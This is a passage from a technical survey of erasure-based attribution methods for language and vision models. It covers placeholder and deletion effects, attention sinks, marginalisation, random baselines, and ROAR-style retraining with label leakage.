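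For text, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string UNKWORDS. The average bias was 0.161 on MedQA and 0.189 on MedMCQA. In the film review example, these values would mean splits of about 78 to 22 and 80 to 20, though the medical questions have more than two options, so this only gives a sense of scale. Deleting the words instead gave a slightly lower bias on MedQA (0.150) and a clearly higher one on MedMCQA (0.259). A linear correction of the model's logits removed most of the shift.

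Researchers still disagree about whether a mask symbol is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees in the case of ordinary next-token models, because nothing in their training links padding or a vector of zeros to an absence of information. A diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, does learn this link for its mask symbol.

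The figures from Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a placeholder is not neutral. However, UNKWORDS is an odd string of letters, and a dedicated mask symbol might do better or worse.

### Shifted positions

Deletion avoids the placeholder but closes up the text. This matters because attention depends on where tokens stand as well as on what they are. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, write the attention weight that position i gives to token j as

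a_ij = exp(s(q_i, k_j, p_ij)) / Σ_w exp(s(q_i, k_w, p_iw))

The query q_i is a vector computed at the current token i, and the key k_j is a vector computed at token j. The term p_ij encodes their positions, and the function s combines q_i, k_j and p_ij into a score. The sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones.

Many current models encode the distance between tokens, and deleting a token changes that distance for many of the remaining pairs. In a text of 100 tokens, deleting the 50th brings each of the 49 tokens before it one place closer to each of the 50 after it. That alters 49 × 50 = 2,450 distances, about half of the 4,851 pairs that remain. Deleting the 2nd token alters only 98, and deleting the last alters none. Two words that matter equally to the prediction could therefore get different scores because one is in the middle of the text and the other is near an end. In models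 that encode each token's absolute position, such as BERT, a deletion changes the position code of every later token.

Deleting a token also removes its term from the softmax denominator. Suppose a head gave the token a weight of 0.2 and the other tokens' scores don't change. The other weights must now add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. If the deleted token had a weight of 0.8, the factor is 5, and the head's output may change drastically even if the token itself contributed nothing to it.

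*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations replace the erased token with a baseline token to keep the length stable. This preserves the distances between the remaining tokens but brings back the placeholder problem.

### Attention sinks and the beginning-of-sequence token

Weights as large as 0.8 are common for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special symbol that many language models place in front of every text. The token is always the same and has no content, yet Barbero and colleagues found that it received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives much attention despite having little meaning.

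Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. When nothing in a text is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and it does the least harm on a token with a small value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to BOS, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

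They argue that sinks also limit how far information spreads from one token to the others. In their test on Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt disturbed the vectors of the other tokens much more without BOS than with it. Leaving out BOS may therefore inflate the erasure scores of every other token.

Barbero and colleagues trained small language models of about 120 million parameters with different arrangements of the BOS token. They then measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on new text with and without the token.

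| Arrangement in training | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| No BOS, only a marker at the end of each document | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS always in first place | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, attention confined to that document | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| BOS always in first place, attention confined to BOS and the current document | 2.67 | 7.78 |

In the first row, the end marker replaces BOS at test time. A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to a choice among about 1,900. The models trained with BOS always in first place were almost useless without it and lost their sink. In the other models, whatever token came first served as the sink.

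The erasure score of BOS would therefore be very large in some of these models and close to zero in others, though the token carries no information about the text in any of them. The large scores correctly show that those models depend on BOS, but the models use it to regulate attention, so it would be misleading to treat the scores as a sign of evidence in the text.

Published models can fall between these extremes. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token of each text in Llama-2-7B. The sink measure at the 16th position rose from almost 0 to 0.76, but it stayed at 0.92 at the first position, which now held an ordinary token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that removing BOS affected the sink at the start of the text only in the shallowest layers. Newer designs may need no sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at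 Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink.

Removing the heads that attend mostly to BOS does far less damage than removing BOS itself. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed such heads from Gemma-3-4B at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Removing a head that does nothing barely changes the output, whereas removing BOS forces all such heads to move their attention to tokens with real content.

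### Image sinks in two kinds of model

Vision-language models, which process image tokens together with text, can have sinks among the image tokens too. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten such models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and drew at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink.

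The researchers could therefore neutralise an image sink without deleting it. They adjusted the part of its key along this direction and left its value vector unchanged. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer before and after the edit. This KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the same input, unlike the earlier one, which compares class frequencies over a dataset.

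In four models with strong image sinks, the divergence was 0.001 to 0.004, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The attention that the image sinks had received went back to the text's sink. Before the edit, these tokens had received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude, because their value vectors were small.

The three Gemma-4 models reacted differently, with divergences of 0.031, 0.132 and 0.531. Most of their layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the question was too far from the text's sink to reach it. Image tokens acted as sinks in those layers instead. Unlike the image sinks in the other four models, they had value vectors of ordinary size, so the model was also using their content. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, a third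 to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a similar difference in how much sinks matter. Switching off a few sink-related dimensions at the language model's own sink token reduced all the model's benchmark scores to 0, while doing the same at a randomly chosen image sink left them near normal.

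Like Cunningham and Muça Cirone, other experimenters protect special tokens in advance. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, replaces question tokens with padding but leaves the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, unchanged. But a fixed list of protected tokens would not have covered the image tokens that act as sinks in Gemma-4.

### Lost evidence or a damaged input

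Erasing tokens from an unchanged model shows how that model behaves on the altered input. Sometimes that is all we need to know. For example, people type incomplete questions, and a system that is 91% confident in its answer to the one-word question "did" will be overconfident with some of its users.

It is harder to infer how the model used the original input. Feng and colleagues regard the low score of "Broncos" as accurate and treat the model's failure to use the word as a flaw. But the score could also be low because the model uses the team's name when it is present and relies on other cues when it is missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help distinguish these explanations. The answer should change to San Jose State if the model uses the name and remain Stanford University if it doesn't.

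Feng and colleagues also gave reduced SNLI sentences produced with one system to another with a different architecture, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The random initial weights of one network are unlikely to explain this agreement. The two systems had probably learned the same shortcuts from the data, since the second sentences in SNLI are known to often reveal the label. If so, the systems may also use some of these shortcuts on complete inputs.

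The other result came from training the model further, with a reward for uncertainty on reduced inputs. Accuracy on complete SQuAD questions hardly changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after), but the average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Two models can be about equally accurate on complete questions and still give very different results under erasure, although the extra training may also have changed how the model processes complete questions.

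When deleting a word lowers the model's output, the drop combines the effects of losing the word's meaning, creating new neighbours, changing the distances between words and rescaling attention. Missingness bias is measured over a whole dataset, so it does not separate these effects. The value of 0.161 on MedQA shows that masking shifted the model's answers overall, but it cannot be subtracted from a particular word's score.

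## Comparing ways to replace the same tokens

Researchers differ in what they substitute for erased tokens. *Tracing the Evidence*, for instance, uses a padding token, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that results depend on this choice, so a fair comparison of attribution methods needs the same replacement throughout. A few experiments measure the dependence directly by removing the same tokens from the same texts and changing only the replacement.

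### Five replacements in one experiment

Hase and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2021 on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. They trained each model with ten random seeds on SNLI and on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from unseen texts and measured how far accuracy fell with each of five replacements:

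- Attention mask: the text stays as it is, but every head gives the removed tokens a weight of zero and scales up its other weights so that they add up to 1.
- Mask symbol: the model's own symbol for a hidden word takes the token's place.
- Deletion: the text closes up around the gap.
- Zero vector: a vector of zeros takes the place of the token's embedding.
- Marginalisation: a separate BERT or RoBERTa proposes words for the gaps, and the experimenters average the classifier's predictions over ten sets of proposals.

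The attention mask and deletion both hide a token completely, but with the attention mask the remaining tokens keep their positions.

The attention mask and the mask symbol did the least damage. The table gives the largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best replacement.

| Model and dataset | Largest lead in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
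| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

The zero vector was up to 10.45 points behind the mask symbol for BERT on SST-2, and marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points behind the best replacement. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or the mask symbol for models not specially trained on incomplete inputs.

They used accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered inputs were. They correctly reasoned that every replacement removes the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from the replacement. But a replacement can lower accuracy without making the input unfamiliar. If BERT fills the gap in "The acting was ___" with "terrible", the result is ordinary English, and "negative" is the correct label for it. That answer is still scored as an error because the original review was positive. Marginalisation is the only one of the five methods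 that can add false evidence in this way.

The procedure also put marginalisation at a disadvantage. For the other four replacements, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Marginalisation was too slow for this, so they drew only one set. With 80% of the tokens removed, the chance that a given token is missing from all ten versions is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The ten versions together therefore included about 89% of the text, while the single marginalised version kept 20%. This difference probably explains some of the 10-point gap.

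The comparison among the other four is sounder, though not perfect. Mask symbols still show the model where words are missing and how many, while deletion does not. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, and a model can still answer correctly when given a very strange input, such as Feng and colleagues' one-word question "did".

The mask symbol may also have done well because BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained with it, so the recommendation may not apply to models trained only to predict the next token.

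### Filling the gap with likely words

Marginalisation has a stronger case when only one word is missing, and that is how Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced it for text. They wanted to keep unfamiliar inputs from inflating the scores of unimportant words. Their method asks BERT how likely each word v in its vocabulary is to fill the gap, runs the classifier with each candidate, and takes the weighted average:

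f(x without i) = Σ_v p(v | the other words) · f(x with v in place i)

This is conditional replacement, with BERT supplying the probabilities. The score of word i is a difference in log-odds:

score(i) = log₂ [f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂ [f(x without i) / (1 − f(x without i))]

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

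In one of their examples, the classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5. BERT's candidates for the same gap include "a", with a probability of 0.009, and "not", with 0.002. The classifier's output is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". If the comma itself has the remaining 0.989, the weighted average of the classifier's outputs is 0.978 and the comma's score falls to 0.07, which seems much more reasonable.

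Across 500 sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with zeros. Kim and colleagues also replaced up to a fifth of each sentence's tokens with words that BERT suggested, in order of importance, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A smaller area means the method found the important words sooner. The area was 0.497 for marginalisation, 0.517 for an unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for zeros.

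The comma's score fell mainly because BERT put the comma back. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, point out that the same thing happens to words that matter. Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, and g the classifier's average output over all the other candidates. Then

f(x) − f(x without i) = f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · g] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − g)

Both f(x) and g lie between 0 and 1, so the change in probability cannot exceed 1 − p, regardless of how the classifier uses the word. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the change can be at most 0.021. Near synonyms shrink the score further, because g will be close to f(x) if BERT proposes, for example, "machinery" for "equipment".

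BERT's first guess was the missing word for 49% of the words in SST, 59% in e-SNLI (SNLI with human explanations) and 65% in MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages. When the guess was correct, BERT gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, the scores of "hot" and "air" in a sentence about hot air balloons stayed near zero, so these scores reflected BERT's predictions far more than the classifier's.

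Leaving the original word out of the average does not help much. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in that sentence, so every other candidate is very unlikely, and the altered sentence would again be unlike normal text.

Pham and colleagues also explain why marginalisation had looked better in the original tests. They repeated the comparison with deletion added as another method, and ran two versions of the test, one that deletes the top-ranked words and one that replaces them with BERT's first guess. Lower values are better.

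| Dataset and test | Scores from marginalisation | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's guess | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's guess | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test replaces tokens the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues used BERT both to produce the scores and to judge them, so their lead of 0.497 to 0.528 is weak evidence that their method is better. The same bias can affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Scores from deletion also agreed better with the words people highlighted, although people may highlight words the classifier never used.

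Deleting one token lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Unnatural gaps are therefore less of a problem for leave-one-out scores than for methods that remove much of a text at once. Accuracy may understate the effect on single scores, though, because a classifier's confidence can fall without its answer changing. When one word is missing, BERT has nearly the whole sentence as context and tends to restore the word, but when 80% are missing, as in Hase and colleagues' harshest condition, its replacements are mostly guesses.

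### Rewriting words to change the answer

Another way to get fluent text is to have a second model rewrite the important words so that the answer changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained such editors from three language models with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters. Each editor learned to reproduce a text from its label and a copy with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked.

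To test an attribution method, they masked the 10% of tokens it ranked highest and had the editor fill the gaps to suit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's answer did not change, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. They considered a method more faithful if the editor had to replace fewer tokens to change the answer.

They also checked how improbable the altered texts were under the classifier, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They computed the same measure for 200 original texts and set a threshold that only 1% of these exceeded. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts above this threshold. The ranges cover the three attribution methods used to choose the tokens and, in the first row, all three editors.

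| Replacement | Gemma fine-tuned on the task (%) | Instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Attention mask | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask symbol | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

The two replacements that did best on BERT and RoBERTa produced very unfamiliar inputs for the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what most people now use. The measures differ, since one is accuracy and the other is the probability of the text, but the results suggest checking the 2021 recommendation before applying it to such a model.

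The results in the fine-tuned column may be too reassuring. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work in which fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. A text full of mask symbols may therefore pass the test because the fine-tuned model has become bad at detecting such text, even though the symbols could still affect its answers.

Rankings of attribution methods were similar across the three editors for both versions of Gemma. For the instruction-tuned version, rankings based on the other replacements agreed poorly. All three editors learned the same task in the same way and could share the same faults, so their agreement is limited evidence that the rankings are correct.

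The larger difficulty is that an editor adds evidence as well as removing it. If it changes "superb" to "dreadful", the answer may change because the text lost praise or because it gained criticism. The test finds places where a new word could change the answer, which can include places where the classifier made little use of the original word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk, that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

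In their tests, some methods did little or no better than choosing tokens at random. With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned classifier on SST-2, the editor had to mask 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient size, 35.5% by erasure, 44.1% by KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), 44.6% at random and 45.7% by integrated gradients. On a news-classification task with the instruction-tuned model, no method was consistently better than random.

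### Random token sets as a baseline

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared replacements and included a random baseline for every input. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI, and sorting news items by topic (AG News). They used attention weights and gradients as attribution methods, with 500 examples per task.

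For each example, they keep the 20% of tokens that the method ranks highest and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other examples in the dataset. They call the second option retrieval infill. It ignores the surrounding words, so it resembles marginal replacement, except that a blacklist excludes tokens that would give away the label. They then compute how much of the original prediction survives:

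retention = [f(kept tokens) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)]

Here f(empty) is the model's output when the prompt contains the instruction but no text. They repeat the measurement with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the chosen set. They call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and anything below 50% "anti-faithful".

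Their worked example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the full text a 0.78 probability of being positive and the empty input a 0.50 probability. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| What remains | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
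| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Both columns have the same two words, but retention halves. Basu and Chakraborty call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful, although 68% would count as faithful on their scale. They describe infill as a way to keep inputs closer to normal text, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is not much more natural than "gorgeous seductive".

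A single example is weak evidence in any case. They compute a p-value as

p = (1 + number of random sets that did at least as well) / (50 + 1)

which gives 5/51 = 0.10 for deletion and 17/51 = 0.33 for infill. The win rates become informative when averaged over many examples.

Attention's average win rate crossed the 55% line in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task when the replacement changed:

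| Model and task | Deletion (%) | Infill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |

For Llama 3.2, attention scores slightly higher than gradients with deletion (86.4% against 83.7%), but with infill it drops below chance while gradients stay at 83.4%. The two tests would therefore lead someone to choose different attribution methods for this model.

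Such large differences are rare, however. The median gap over all 28 combinations is about 3 points, and only three gaps exceed 20. Two of those are on IMDB, where most models did better with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while infill at least preserves its length. The two methods nearly agree for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

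These win rates already include a random baseline, so the baseline does not remove the influence of the replacement. It corrects for damage that replacing any set of the same size would cause, but not for damage that depends on which tokens remain. For example, two adjectives may keep their meaning among random words better than an article and a noun would. Agreement between deletion and infill is reassuring, as Basu and Chakraborty argue, but both leave fragments that nobody would write, and a shared flaw would not make their results disagree.

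With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients, which often ranked a function word at the start of the text highest. In the "gorgeous" sentence, for example, gradients from Llama 3.1 picked "a" and beat none of the random sets. But for about half of the 18, it would be safer to conclude that the method was no better than chance than that it was worse. Nine have win rates between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for other results mostly extend 2 to 5 points either way. Counting ties as losses also lowers the rates slightly.

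Other choices can matter as much as the choice of replacement. Rewording GPT-2's prompt on SST-2 moved attention's win rate between 43.4% and 72.7%, whereas switching between deletion and infill changed it by 8 points. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 was also right on only 31% of the e-SNLI examples, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels, so some of these tests measure which words influenced what was effectively a guess. Mask symbols also worked poorly for GPT-2. In a test on 100 SST-2 examples, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with unknown-word or padding symbols, so Basu and Chakraborty dropped such symbols for models of this kind.

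### Raw scores and win rates

Basu and Chakraborty also compared their method, ICE, with ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on written reasoning, where they removed whole sentences instead of tokens. They tested ten models on six tasks with both measures, for 120 cases in total. They counted an ERASER result as positive if the comprehensiveness score was above 0.5, and an ICE result as positive if the win rate was above 55%. The results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only ERASER's was positive.

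In one such case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tested on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86, so removing the selected steps had a large effect. But the win rate was only 20%, because removing random steps usually had an even larger effect. A high raw score can therefore reflect how badly any removal damages the text.

The comparison is a little unfair to ERASER. Basu and Chakraborty set an absolute cut-off for ERASER and a relative one for ICE, so some disagreement was inevitable. DeYoung and colleagues had also printed random baselines beside their scores, so readers could already make a relative comparison. ICE adds a separate test for each input. Its win rate counts a narrow win over a random set as much as a wide one, so Basu and Chakraborty also report the size of the difference.

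### Keeping the same amount of text

ICE's random sets always keep as many tokens as the method under test. The "soft" tests, which use each token's score s_i as the probability of keeping it and otherwise put a vector of zeros in its place, have no such fixed number. The expected share of tokens kept is the average score:

share kept = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m) / m

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measures how unequal this makes the comparison. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scoring kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17 and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scoring got 0.132 on the test that rewards keeping the right words, better than every method except the paper's own, Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words. The other methods got between 0.032 and 0.089.

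The remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text, so that the average equals a target π:

(s_1^α + s_2^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

In an invented example, method A scores the four words of a text 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and method B scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A's scores are the squares of B's, so both methods rank the words identically, but A keeps 1.16 words on average and B keeps 1.8. Setting π = 0.45 gives an exponent α of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which makes their scores identical. The adjustment never changes the ranking, and repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 yields a curve for each method.

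With this control, random scores came last on average in the test that keeps high-scoring words, for both models in the main comparison. In the test that removes those words, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average in the removal test on both models, but on one of them it drops to fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

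The test divides the change in the model's output by the change when every embedding is zero. On the BoolQ model, all the methods scored between 1.5 and 2.4, so partly erasing a passage changed the output more than erasing everything did. The most likely reason is that mixing real words with zero vectors has effects of its own. Equalising the amount of text does not remove these effects, and the paper acknowledges that its altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

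It also proposes a variant that addresses part of the problem. The experimenter stores the attention weights from the original text and reuses them after replacing a token with a vector of zeros, so that heads cannot shift their attention. Changes in the output then come mainly from the loss of the token's content. Comparing them with the changes in an ordinary erasure run, where attention can shift, gives an estimate of how much of the token's erasure score comes from the model redirecting its attention.

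## Retraining the model after removal

A model that has never met a gap in its input may respond to the gap itself, whatever fills it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new model on data with the same gaps. They designed their procedure, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), for images, where the features are pixels:

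1. Train a model on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share t of the pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of t, and do the same with randomly chosen pixels.

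Lower accuracy counts in a method's favour, because it suggests the method found pixels the new model needs. Accuracy varies from one training run to the next, so Hooker and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting. They compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs.

### Artificial data and photographs

They first tried ROAR on an artificial problem with 16 features and a known answer:

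x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, while z, η and ε are random and vary between examples. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

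The experiment on photographs used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The network classified 76.68% of the complete images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5% without retraining, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

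The attribution methods did surprisingly badly. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of networks retrained after each method chose 90% of the pixels for removal.

| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge filter, which ignores the model | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients | 70.38 |
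| SmoothGrad-Squared, based on gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, based on gradients | 10.41 |

Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than removing random pixels. Using SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad to choose the pixels lowered it far more than random removal. Both methods compute scores for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was no better than random.

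Part of the reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a method that removes scattered pixels leaves similar ones behind. The two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects. But random removal also leaves neighbours behind, so redundancy can explain why a method does no better than random removal, but not why it does worse. Later work found two further causes, both discussed below. The outline of the removed pixels can reveal the category, and so can pixels with negative scores.

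### Unused features and duplicated ones

If accuracy stays the same after removal and retraining, the removed features may have been useless to the model, or other features may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by measuring accuracy across the whole range of t, the fraction of features removed. If features duplicate one another, accuracy should hold steady and then fall sharply once the last copy is removed.

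That is hard to rely on, because their own artificial data produced a flat line followed by a drop when the ranking was wrong. They also acknowledge that ROAR can fail outright for a rule such as "A or D" if the model ignores some redundant inputs. A random ranking may then appear to beat the best possible one. In such cases they advise recomputing the importance scores after every retraining, which would have taken too much computation for their experiments.

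Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, did this for text. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may judge it by "great" alone, in which case a faithful method gives "liked" a low score. Once "great" has gone, a retrained model can use "liked" instead, so its performance holds up and the method looks bad. Their procedure, Recursive ROAR, therefore works in rounds:

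1. Score the tokens with the current model and mask another 10% of them, leaving earlier masks in place.
2. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
3. Use the new model to compute the scores for the next round.

In the example, the second round should find "liked" and mask it. On the 16-feature problem, using a linear model's weights as importance scores, Recursive ROAR matched the result of removing features in the correct order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

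Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets to test two kinds of model, RoBERTa and the recurrent network with attention that Jain and Wallace had used in their criticism of attention weights. The datasets included film reviews, sentence pairs from SNLI, hospital records of about 2,200 tokens, and bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles. They replaced tokens with a mask symbol instead of deleting them because the length of a text can be a clue to its label.

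For each method they plotted performance against the share of tokens masked, next to the same curve for random masking. A curve below the random one is evidence of faithfulness. They summarised each plot in one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

A method scores 0 if it does no better than random, and below 0 if it does worse. The table gives some of the results as percentages. RoBERTa has no entry for attention because there is no agreed way to combine its many heads into one score per token.

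| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, recurrent | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST, recurrent | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST, RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-3, recurrent | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was best across all datasets and models. Integrated gradients went from last to first on SNLI when the model changed, and from first to last between SST and bAbI-3. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Attention, which Jain and Wallace found agreed poorly with leave-one-out scores, did well on most of the same datasets. Most of the curves fell fastest over the first 10% to 20% of tokens, so the methods seem better at finding the few most important tokens than at ranking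 the rest.

The recursion made the most difference on repetitive texts. On the records used to detect diabetes, gradients beat random masking only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores. Rounds of 10% are still coarse. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy was 65% after about 30 tokens were masked in one round, but 30% after 10 tokens were masked in separate rounds. RACU therefore depends partly on the size of the rounds, although the main conclusions held for both sizes.

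### Labels that leak through the mask

On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%, although removing tokens should never help a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues attribute such rises to leakage. They compute attribution scores for the correct label, so the choice of tokens to mask depends on that label. Suppose "bad" supports a negative verdict and the method masks it only in negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains must then be in a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this rule.

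Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a similar leak in images. For example, if a model is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution method will mark the object, and ROAR will paint over it. But the painted area still shows which side the object was on, so the retrained model can be correct every time, and ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

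To separate the two sources of information, Rong and colleagues write C for the category, M for the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ for the altered image. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information in the remaining pixels when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If a fixed colour fills the gaps, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

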